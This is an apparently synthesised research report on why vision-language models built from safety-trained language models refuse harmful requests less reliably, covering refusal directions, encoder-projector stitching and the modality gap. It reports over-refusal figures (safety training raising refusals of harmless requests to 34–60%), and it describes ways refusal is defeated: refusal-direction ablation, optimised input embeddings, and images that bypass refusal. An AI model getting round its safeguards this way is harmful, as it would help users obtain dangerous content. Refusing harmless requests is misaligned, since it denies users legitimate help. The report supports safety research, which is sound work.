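# How new encoders affect the refusal behaviour of safety-trained language models

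## How an encoder is attached to a safety-trained language model

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers usually build one from a finished language model, called the backbone, and an encoder, a separately trained network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors. They join the two with a small trained module called a projector (also called an adapter or connector). Developers build models that accept speech the same way, with an audio encoder. Before the encoder is attached, the backbone has normally gone through safety training, which uses text to teach it to refuse requests for help with malware, weapons, fraud and so on.

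A safety-trained language model often refuses less reliably once an encoder is attached. It can refuse a request sent as plain text but answer it fully when an image is included, even an unrelated one. The leading explanation is that image inputs may put the language model into internal states that its text-only safety training never covered.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up a vector, the token embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary item. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the step as

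$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state (the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$), and $h_i^0$ is the token embedding. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position of a prompt has access to the whole prompt. The model computes the first token of its answer from the final-layer hidden state at that position. Studies of refusal therefore mostly read the hidden state there, and in this report "hidden state" means the one at that position unless another is given.

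### How safety training teaches refusal

A base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, answers many harmful requests. The usual measure is the unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B had an unsafe rate of 39.0% before any post-training and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

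Besides imitation, other methods include preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one, and reasoning-augmented training, which teaches the model to reason in writing about a request before deciding whether to answer or refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied all three methods to three base models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. The imitation and reasoning runs used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. On a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised with known attack techniques, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with imitation, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with preference optimisation. The preference run used a different set of 11,179 prompts, which may explain part of its better result.

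The training also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. The same Llama model refused 6.0% of these requests before the training and between 34% and 60% after it, depending on the method. Gemma-2-9B with reasoning was the exception, refusing 0.8%.

Safety training may have a fairly shallow effect. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions and found that the two differ most in the first few tokens of the answer. A base model looks much safer if researchers force its answer to begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", because a refusal naturally follows such an opening. Whether a model refuses therefore depends heavily on the first token, which the model predicts from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

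### Judges and the unsafe rate

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, define the unsafe rate over $N$ prompts as

$$\text{Unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{J(y_i)=\text{True}\}$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$, $J$ is a judge that outputs True for a harmful answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each such answer. The formula is simple and nearly all the difficulty sits in $J$. Studies involve thousands of answers, so the judge is almost always a program.

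The scoring method that needs the least compute searches answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) count refusals this way in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. An answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless, so a refusal rate from phrase matching does not convert directly into an unsafe rate. Yang and colleagues use Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human judgements of harmful content. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) ask a general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether each answer is safe.

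Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six common judges of this kind against human labels. The best, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. On a harder set without outright refusals, a judge that gives a single overall verdict had a precision of only 64.7%, so more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful attacks were failed attacks according to the human labels. Such false positives raise the measured unsafe rate. The six judges did not include Beaver-dam-7B or the Llama judge, so the error rates of those two remain unknown.

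In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the same judge model but varied the wording of its prompt in twelve ways, and found that measured rates of harmful answers changed by up to 24.2 percentage points. The ranking of the six tested models changed less, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be an identical order. Comparisons within one study that uses the same prompts and judge throughout are therefore much more reliable than comparisons of percentages across papers.

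### The refusal direction

If safety training leaves its mark on the hidden state, one can look for the mark. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a remarkably simple one in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Take a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones, record the hidden state $h^l(x)$ for each request $x$ at layer $l$, and subtract one average from the other:

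$$r^l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h^l(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h^l(x)$$

The result is the refusal direction. Some studies instead sort the requests by how the model responded. D'Incà and colleagues, for example, keep only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted.

Dividing $r^l$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$, and the dot product $\hat r\cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state $h$ points towards refusal. Two interventions show that this direction affects refusal and doesn't just correlate with it. Ablation removes the component of $h$ along $\hat r$, replacing $h$ with $h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha\hat r$, and with a large enough $\alpha$ the model refuses harmless requests too.

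Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. A literature review in *Minionese* (2026) describes families of directions that can each control refusal, and evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base model with three methods and found that each produced a different refusal direction. A direction from one model may therefore fit another badly, even when the two are the same backbone before and after it was trained to handle images.

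### One image, from pixels to answer

Much of the research on weakened refusals uses LLaVA or its successor, LLaVA-1.5. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 processes an image as follows.

1. Software resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all.
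2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained together so that an image and its matching caption get similar vectors.
3. The projector, a two-layer network, maps each of these vectors to one of 4,096 numbers, as *OnceSelect* (2026) specifies. That is the size of a token embedding in the backbone, Vicuna-7B.
4. The 576 projected vectors, called visual tokens, go into the input sequence alongside the embeddings of the user's text. Neo and colleagues write the full input as $X=[E_A;E_T]$, image part first.
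5. The 32 layers that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) counts in the backbone process the whole sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

The visual tokens bypass the lookup table and enter the model where token embeddings would, so they need not match the vector of any word. With a request of twenty tokens, the image takes up about 97% of the positions in the sequence, and the last position can attend to all the image positions.

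Other models connect the encoder differently. InternVL3.5 merges neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 visual tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL also adds image features directly to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). A study of such a model that examines only the projected inputs will therefore miss part of the encoder's influence.

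### The two training stages

Developers usually train the combined model in two stages. The first uses images with captions: 595,000 pairs for the original LLaVA and 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5. The encoder and the backbone stay frozen, which means that training leaves their weights alone, and only the projector changes. Yang and colleagues give the loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pre}}=-\log P_\Theta\big(X_a\mid f_W(H_v)\big)$$

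where $H_v$ is the encoder's output, $f_W$ the projector with weights $W$, $X_a$ the caption, and $P_\Theta$ the probability that the backbone assigns to it. Training adjusts $W$ until the frozen backbone finds the right caption likely. Liu, Li and colleagues liken this to training a "visual tokenizer" for the language model. When the stage ends, the backbone is still, number for number, the model that its developers trained on text.

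The second stage is instruction tuning. The data now consist of an image, an instruction $X_{\text{instruct}}$ and a good response $X_a$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log P_\Theta\big(X_a\mid X_{\text{instruct}},f_W(H_v)\big)$$

This stage usually changes the backbone as well as the projector. LLaVA used 158,000 examples of three kinds, which were conversations about images, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. Refusals were not a category. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 examples (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). D'Incà and colleagues note that multimodal models generally inherit their safety from the backbone and get little safety training of their own.

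Keeping the backbone frozen throughout training seems safer for refusal, but it reduces capability. *VILA* (2023) found that training only the projector during instruction tuning gave poor results. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged but trains small additional matrices alongside them, and these still change what the backbone computes.

Newer models keep the two stages in the same order but use more data in each. Qwen3-VL's developers first train only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, then train every part, including the encoder, on roughly a trillion more. The second stage includes text-only data to preserve the backbone's language ability. MOSS-VL feeds images in through new attention layers inside the backbone, but its developers also train the new parts first and the full model afterwards (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*,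 2026).

### The puzzle and four claims about it

Even a blank image can turn a refusal into an answer, as both Liu, Shang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues point out, although the words of the request are the same and the image adds no meaning to them. It would be less surprising if an image with harmful content caused trouble, since the text-trained backbone was not trained to refuse pictures.

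The term "safety-trained" applies only loosely to Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA. *TuCo* (2025) notes that Vicuna was fine-tuned only to follow instructions, whereas Llama 2 was also trained on safety data. Vicuna does refuse many harmful requests, presumably because its training conversations contained refusals, but its tendency to refuse may be weaker than that of a backbone with dedicated safety training. The effects measured in LLaVA may therefore be smaller in a model built on such a backbone.

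Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed that the encoder and the backbone produce representations in different regions of the model's internal space because they were trained separately. In their account, an image then moves the hidden state away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse. This explanation combines four claims, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. Projected inputs lie away from text inputs. If visual tokens turned out to sit among ordinary token embeddings, the explanation would fail at the first step.
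2. The displacement persists into later layers. The backbone might absorb an unusual input within a few layers and carry on as if it had received text.
3. The displacement changes the part of the hidden state on which refusal depends. Write $\delta=h(x,\text{image})-h(x)$ for the change that an image makes to the hidden state of request $x$. A large $\delta$ at right angles to the refusal direction has $\hat r\cdot\delta=0$ and leaves that component exactly where it was. So the size of the shift settles little, and its direction matters more.
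4. This displacement, and not a change in the backbone's weights, causes the unsafe answers. Instruction tuning alters the backbone and could wear away refusal by itself, whatever the input. A comparison of the original text model with the finished vision-language model mixes the two causes, because both the weights and the input differ. Separating them takes either one set of weights run with and without an image, or a backbone that stayed frozen throughout.

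## What the projector learns: stitching and soft prompts

Whether visual tokens end up near word embeddings depends partly on the projector's training objective. Before vision-language models became common, researchers compared separately trained networks by joining them with small trained maps, a technique called stitching.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested whether two image classifiers capture the same information. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, AlexNet, with a linear map, and trained only the map. AlexNet alone had an error of 43% on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. Without the map, the combined network's error was above 99%. With the map after the first layer, it performed as well as AlexNet. With the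 map after the fifth layer, its error was 50% if the other network had also been trained on ImageNet, and 65% if it had been trained on photographs of places.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let $r$ be the early layers of the first network, $g$ the later layers of the second network $A$, and $L$ the loss on the task. The stitch $s$ comes from a family of simple maps, and the stitching penalty is

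$$\min_{s}\,L(g\circ s\circ r)-L(A)$$

which is the cost of replacing the second network's own early layers. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had penalties of at most 3 percentage points. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network and got a high penalty, so the map wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

A low penalty is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems because, as Bansal and colleagues note, the stitch has to match the second network's representation only in the subspace that matters for a low loss.

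### Joining an image encoder to a frozen language model

A projector is a stitch whose second network is an entire language model. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) is the cleanest test of how much such a stitch can do. It froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and trained a single linear layer between them on about 3 million captioned images. It compared three encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had been trained to match images with full captions, NF-ResNet-50 to sort images into named classes, and BEIT to fill in hidden parts of images without any words.

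| Encoder | Caption score on COCO (CIDEr-D) | Accuracy on questions about images | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |

The caption score rewards informative words that also appear in human captions. On the questions, GPT-J scored 37.0% without an image when given four worked examples. Adding CLIP raised that by only about 3 points, and adding BEIT lowered it. Without worked examples, CLIP helped more, raising the score from 20.6% to 33.3%.

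BEIT's captions were often wrong, but when they named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as in the mistakes made with CLIP. BEIT seems to convey what things look like but not what they are called. Further training on image classification raised its caption score to 51.0, which suggests that it had lacked labels rather than a better architecture. The number of vectors each encoder supplied per image doesn't explain the ranking, since BEIT supplied 196 and NF-ResNet-50 only 2.

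A version of the system that also trained the CLIP encoder and small extra layers inside GPT-J scored 47.5 on captions, below the 54.9 of the linear map alone. Merullo and colleagues also compared how the networks arrange ten kinds of animals before any projection, and found that GPT-J's arrangement had very little correlation with any encoder's. A stitch can evidently work well even between spaces that look dissimilar by a standard geometric measure.

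The experiment shows that a frozen language model can use projected images without having been trained on any. But GPT-J is a base model with no safety training, so the experiment can't show what happens to refusal.

### What the caption loss leaves free

Write $v_1,\dots,v_k=f_W(H_v)$ for the projected vectors of one image and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ for the tokens of its caption. Token by token, the loss of the first training stage is

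$$\mathcal L(W)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_\Theta\big(t_i\mid v_1,\dots,v_k,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

With the backbone and the encoder frozen, the projector's weights $W$ can lower the loss only by changing the vectors $v_j$, as the gradient makes explicit:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v_j}\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial W}$$

So training rewards a projected vector only for making the right caption more likely. The formula has no term such as $\min_e\lVert v_j-e\rVert$, the distance from $v_j$ to the nearest token embedding $e$, though developers can add a term that narrows this gap, as Yang and colleagues do. The formula also has no term for refusal, since the prompts contain no harmful requests and the captions contain no refusals.

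If adding some vector $n$ to $v_j$ leaves the probability of every training caption unchanged, then $v_j$ and $v_j+n$ have the same loss, so training does not push the projector toward either one. But $n$ might still change how the backbone responds when a harmful request follows the image.

The loss allows projected vectors to lie far from text but doesn't require it. There is even some pressure to keep them close, because the backbone has only processed token embeddings and might make poor use of very different vectors. Where the vectors end up is an empirical question, and the best indirect evidence comes from stitched image classifiers.

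Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching together layers at very different depths could give high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced representations that were unlike those the second network normally receives but happened to give the right answers. Their numerical check of this was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the suspicion. They trained stitches either on the task loss alone or by direct matching, which minimises the distance to the representation that the second network would have computed for the same image. For every layer, they trained a detector to tell normal representations from abnormal ones. Stitches trained on the task loss kept excellent accuracy but mostly produced abnormal representations, which in most cases the detector separated completely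 from normal ones. Abnormal representations appeared even in some cases where they stitched a layer to itself and started training from the identity map, which was already a perfect solution. Direct matching gave normal representations whenever it gave high accuracy.

A projector trained on captions resembles the stitches trained on task loss. It can't be trained by direct matching in the same way, because a text-only backbone has no representation of its own for an image. Projectors therefore probably produce unusual inputs too, but this is an extrapolation from small image classifiers to language models.

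### Why a small mismatch can grow

A projector feeds into the bottom of the backbone, so every layer processes its output. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* that stitching is harder near the bottom. They joined large vision models, mainly DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. They connected the models with a two-layer network like LLaVA-1.5's projector and tested the result mainly on classifying satellite images.

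Both usual ways of training the stitch had problems. With the task loss, a stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 of 24 reached an accuracy of 25.1%, while simple classifiers on the two unstitched models reached 46.7% and 53.5%. At layer 22 the same method reached 68.6%. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 2 to optimisation, because the training signal has to travel back through many frozen layers to a stitch that starts from random weights. Direct matching did better at layer 2, with 49.4%, but the frozen layers above seem to have amplified a mismatch on the order of $10^{-3}$ at the stitch into a much larger difference at the output.

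To fix this, Mai and colleagues first train the stitch so that the final features match those of the second model, then continue with the task loss. This raised accuracy to 51.7% at layer 2 and 71.8% at layer 22. The stitched models also beat versions in which the same stitch was inserted into a single model, so the extra trainable layers don't fully explain the gain.

Caption training seems to avoid the optimisation failure, perhaps because every token of a caption provides a training signal, whereas an image classifier gets one label per image. The amplification is more relevant to refusal, because a loss at the output corrects differences that would spoil the caption but not those that affect only the answers to harmful requests. A projector whose outputs looked close to text could therefore still leave a significant displacement in later layers.

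### Can a stitch carry safety-related directions?

A projector might still preserve refusal if it mapped harmful content in an image onto the directions that the backbone uses for harmful text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) give some reason for hope in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained linear maps with an offset between the hidden states of smaller and larger models of the same family, then used the maps to transfer probes (simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states) and steering vectors.

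Probes trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on a 160-million-parameter one, without retraining, once the map had converted the larger model's hidden states. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a Gemma 2 model answer in a given language and moved them between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

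The refusal direction is also a linear feature, so a good stitch between two related language models could plausibly transfer it, but Chen and colleagues tested no refusal or safety vectors. They found that features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Harmfulness is presumably a matter of meaning, so one would have to test its transfer case by case.

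The step from there to projectors is larger still, because Chen and colleagues trained their maps to match hidden states between two models that could read the same text. An image encoder has no refusal behaviour, and the caption loss doesn't train the projector to match hidden states. At best, the encoder might represent that a picture shows a weapon, and the projector might pass this on in a form that the backbone treats like the word "weapon". BEIT's trouble with naming animals suggests that some of an image's content can reach the backbone while its category is lost.

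### Projected images as soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that researchers find by training and that need not match any vocabulary item. Normally they freeze the model, train the vectors until the model does some task well, and then use the same vectors for every input. Merullo and colleagues also call their projected images soft prompts, but they train the projector's weights instead, and the projector then computes new vectors for each image.

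Soft prompts matter here because they can have a strong effect on refusal. Input embeddings that someone has optimised for the purpose can defeat it. They can also make a model safer, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, demonstrate with text prompts and unchanged model weights. Their method treats the embeddings of the user's prompt, a matrix $X$, as something to adjust while the model is in use:

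1. The model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The highest score is $\Phi(X)$. If it is below 0.1, the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, the procedure adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, gets a new answer and scores it, for $N$ different draws of noise. Eight draws are enough.
3. It estimates which way the harm score rises,

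$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the noise, and takes a small step the other way, $X\leftarrow X-\eta\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, with step size $\eta$.
4. If the result points in too different a direction from the original embeddings, the procedure pulls it back. Then it repeats, up to ten times.

On 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around safety training, the number of answers the service flagged fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B. Two other models also reached 0, but Gemma 3 1B, the smallest, fell only from 278 to 59. Llama usually needed one step. A rival defence that adds undirected noise to the embeddings left 199 of Llama's answers flagged, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

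These figures measure harmful text, not refusal. A model can score well by giving a harmless answer, and a refusal can score badly if it repeats the harmful request. The moderation service is also both the optimisation target and the measure of the result, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

The steps were so small that every adjusted embedding was still closest to its original token, and so decoded to it. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the sparsity of the vocabulary, which has roughly 100,000 items in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. Each token has a large region around it, and the model's behaviour can vary within that region. An input can therefore decode to ordinary text and still produce a different answer than that text would.

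We can't infer from any of this how ordinary images affect refusal. An optimiser searches for one input with a chosen effect, and its success proves only that such an input exists. Ordinary images, such as a holiday photograph or a blank square, aren't selected for their effect on refusal. The projector also limits which inputs any image can produce. A linear map from CLIP's 3,072 numbers to GPT-J's 4,096 can span at most 3,072 dimensions of the input space at each position, and natural images presumably occupy a small part of that.

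Saglam and Kalogerias also report that reversing their procedure failed to produce meaningfully harmful answers. They infer that safety training leaves a broad region around ordinary prompts in which small changes don't undo refusal. If so, an unselected image would have to make a larger change to the input to undo refusal. It might, because it adds hundreds of new vectors beside the request's embeddings, though it leaves those embeddings unchanged. Researchers have measured how far such vectors lie from text embeddings.

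## Where projector outputs land relative to text

The leading explanation is based on the claim that projected inputs lie apart from text inputs. The modality gap is the measured distance between a model's representations of text and its representations of another kind of input. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give sharply different results for the same vectors.

### Length, distance and MIR

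The simplest measure is the length of a vector, $\lVert v\rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Another is the distance from a visual token to the nearest text token embedding. Some studies instead find the embedding with the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares only their directions.

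Suppose a model's embeddings have only two dimensions and its vocabulary has two words, "cat" at $(1,0)$ and "car" at $(0,1)$. The projector turns an image patch into $v=(40,30)$. This vector has length 50, while each word's embedding has length 1. Its distance to "cat", the nearest word, is 49.2, about 35 times the distance of 1.41 between the two words. Yet its cosine similarity with "cat" is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. If it were scaled to length 1, it would be 0.63 from "cat", closer than "car" is. The vector is therefore far from both words, even though it points in a direction fairly close to that of "cat".

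The Modality Integration Rate (MIR) compares all the image vectors with all the text vectors, at every layer. Yang and colleagues give it as

$$\text{MIR}=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\,\omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

where $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the vectors at the image and text positions in layer $k$. The factor $\alpha_k$ rescales both sets so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the centres and the spreads of the two sets:

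$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_v-\mu_t\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_v\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a set and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. If each vector were a single number, the formula would be $(\mu_v-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_v-\sigma_t)^2$, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If the text values at one layer have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the image values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the distance is $9+4=13$. If the only other layer has a distance of 5, MIR is the logarithm of $13+5=18$, or about 2.9 with natural logarithms. A higher MIR means a larger gap.

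Because $\alpha_k$ multiplies both sets, it does not change their relative lengths. Image vectors that pointed the same way as text vectors but were 40 times as long would still have a high MIR.

### Visual tokens are much longer than token embeddings

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured vector lengths in four open models before and after the projector.

| Model | Encoder output | After the projector | Token embeddings | Visual tokens relative to text |
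|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 times |
| KimiVL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 6 times |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 6 times |

LLaVA-1.5's projector makes the vectors longer. The other three models have a normalisation layer in the projector, which shortens the vectors but leaves them longer than those of text tokens. Lengths also vary widely around the averages. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation is 45.6, larger than the mean, so some visual tokens must be far longer than 40.

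These developers also trained their backbones on images, but the difference appears without that training. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three encoders to three backbones and trained only the projector, on captions. In all nine combinations, the visual tokens were longer than text tokens, often 10 to 100 times longer. With Llama 3 and Qwen2 as backbones, some visual tokens had lengths above 100,000. The longest had large values across nearly all of their roughly 4,000 components, so a few extreme components don't explain their length.

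It isn't obvious that length should matter. In current backbones, each attention or feed-forward step first normalises the vector to a standard length, so the step itself computes the same thing for a long vector as for a short one. But the model then adds the result to the original, unnormalised vector, and an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If the addition has size $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with the original vector $h$, then $h$ turns by an angle $\theta$ given by

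$$\tan\theta=\frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert+C\cos\phi}$$

With $C=1$ and $\phi=90°$, a text vector of length 1 turns by 45 degrees, but a visual token of length 40 turns by only 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues call this "representational inertia", and it would make a displacement at the image positions last through many layers.

Measurements mostly agree with the formula. In the four models, visual tokens changed direction less from layer to layer than text tokens did, and the difference was smaller in the models with a smaller gap in length. With frozen backbones, Krojer and colleagues found that a text token's cosine similarity to its embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's similarity to its own starting vector often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers.

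Ovis 2.5, which builds its visual tokens from a learned table of visual "words", is the one clear exception. Its visual tokens have an average length of 64, against 1.38 for text, yet Li and colleagues found that the two kinds changed at almost the same rate. Length alone therefore can't explain how fast visual tokens change. Training the backbone on images seems to matter too. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers did this, the visual tokens' similarity to their starting point fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers.

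Li and colleagues also tried removing the difference in length. They placed a normalisation layer after the projector, set it to the average length of the backbone's token embeddings, and trained a LLaVA-style model on Llama 3.2 3B. The model's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The largest gain, from 45.2 to 53.2, was on MMLU, a text-only knowledge test. With Qwen2.5 7B as the backbone, the same change lowered scores on some image benchmarks until they also corrected a problem with weak training signals. The benchmarks all test general ability, so the effect of matched lengths on refusal remains unknown, though testing it would be easy and informative.

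### The thirtyfold distance in LLaVA

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between individual vectors at the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the version instruction-tuned with LoRA. Image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other, both after the caption stage and after instruction tuning.

The thirtyfold distance is weaker support for the claim than it appears, because most of it could come from length. With the lengths that Li and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5, two text vectors of length 1.08 at right angles are 1.5 apart, while a visual token of length 40 is about 40 away from every text vector, whichever way it points. The ratio is therefore about 26 from length alone, and it would be higher if text embeddings were somewhat similar to each other. So the thirtyfold distance confirms that visual tokens are long but gives almost no information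 about their direction.

### Comparing visual tokens with text in context

Direction can be compared with more than one kind of text vector. A token embedding represents a word before the model has taken any context into account. A few layers later, the vector at the same position also reflects the words before it, so "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" has a different vector from "clocks" in another sentence. Krojer and colleagues used such vectors as the reference in a method called LatentLens:

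1. They ran about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the backbone and stored the vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary item at each layer.
2. For each visual token, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, whatever layer those came from.
3. They gave GPT-5 the image, with the relevant patch marked, and the five matching words. If at least one word was related to the patch, the token counted as interpretable.

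LatentLens compares its method with two older ones. EmbeddingLens looks for the most similar token embeddings. LogitLens applies the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next word. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens.

The 15 models include the nine with frozen backbones and six finished models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged between 55% and 62% with LatentLens, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33% to 35%. It isn't clear why these two larger models did worse, since the still larger Molmo-72B reached 78%.

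The criterion is lenient because it accepts loose associations and words for things elsewhere in the picture. The judge, GPT-5, matched human labels in 84% of 1,020 cases, so it also adds some error. But leniency can't explain most of the result, because in one combination that Krojer and colleagues followed through training, only about 12% of tokens were interpretable after 100 steps, and 71% were at the end.

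Before the backbone had processed them, visual tokens were unexpectedly most similar to stored text vectors from the middle of the network, typically layers 8 to 16. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, most of the best matches for input tokens came from layer 8. All six finished models showed a similar pattern, though in Qwen2-VL the matches came from only as far as layer 4. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which has already combined information from across the image, much as the backbone's early layers combine information from a sentence. A frozen backbone changes visual tokens slowly, so they may reach its middle layers nearly unchanged, in roughly the form those layers handle for text.

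But the best match is often weak. In some combinations of language model and encoder, including Llama 3 with CLIP, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its best match at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4 (angles of about 80 and 68 degrees). Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the visual tokens do partly resemble their matches. The two clusters may also mean that some visual tokens align with text much better than others, perhaps those that show objects rather than background.

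When the caption training was repeated with a different random seed, only about half of a token's five best matches stayed the same, but the share of interpretable tokens barely changed. Replacing the projector with a single linear layer also made little difference. The training task mattered more. When a projector was trained only to help the model answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, the share of interpretable tokens was 34 percentage points lower, and none of its matches agreed with those of the caption-trained projector. Caption training apparently pushes visual tokens towards text with a related meaning, even though its loss contains no term for similarity to text.

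Whether visual tokens are "off the distribution" of text depends on which text representations they are compared with. They are far from the token embeddings, mainly because of their vector length, and most don't match a related word's embedding by direction. A majority do match something relevant when compared by direction with representations of text in context. Visual tokens are therefore off-distribution relative to the embeddings that the backbone's first layer was trained to receive, but the claim is much weaker for the middle layers.

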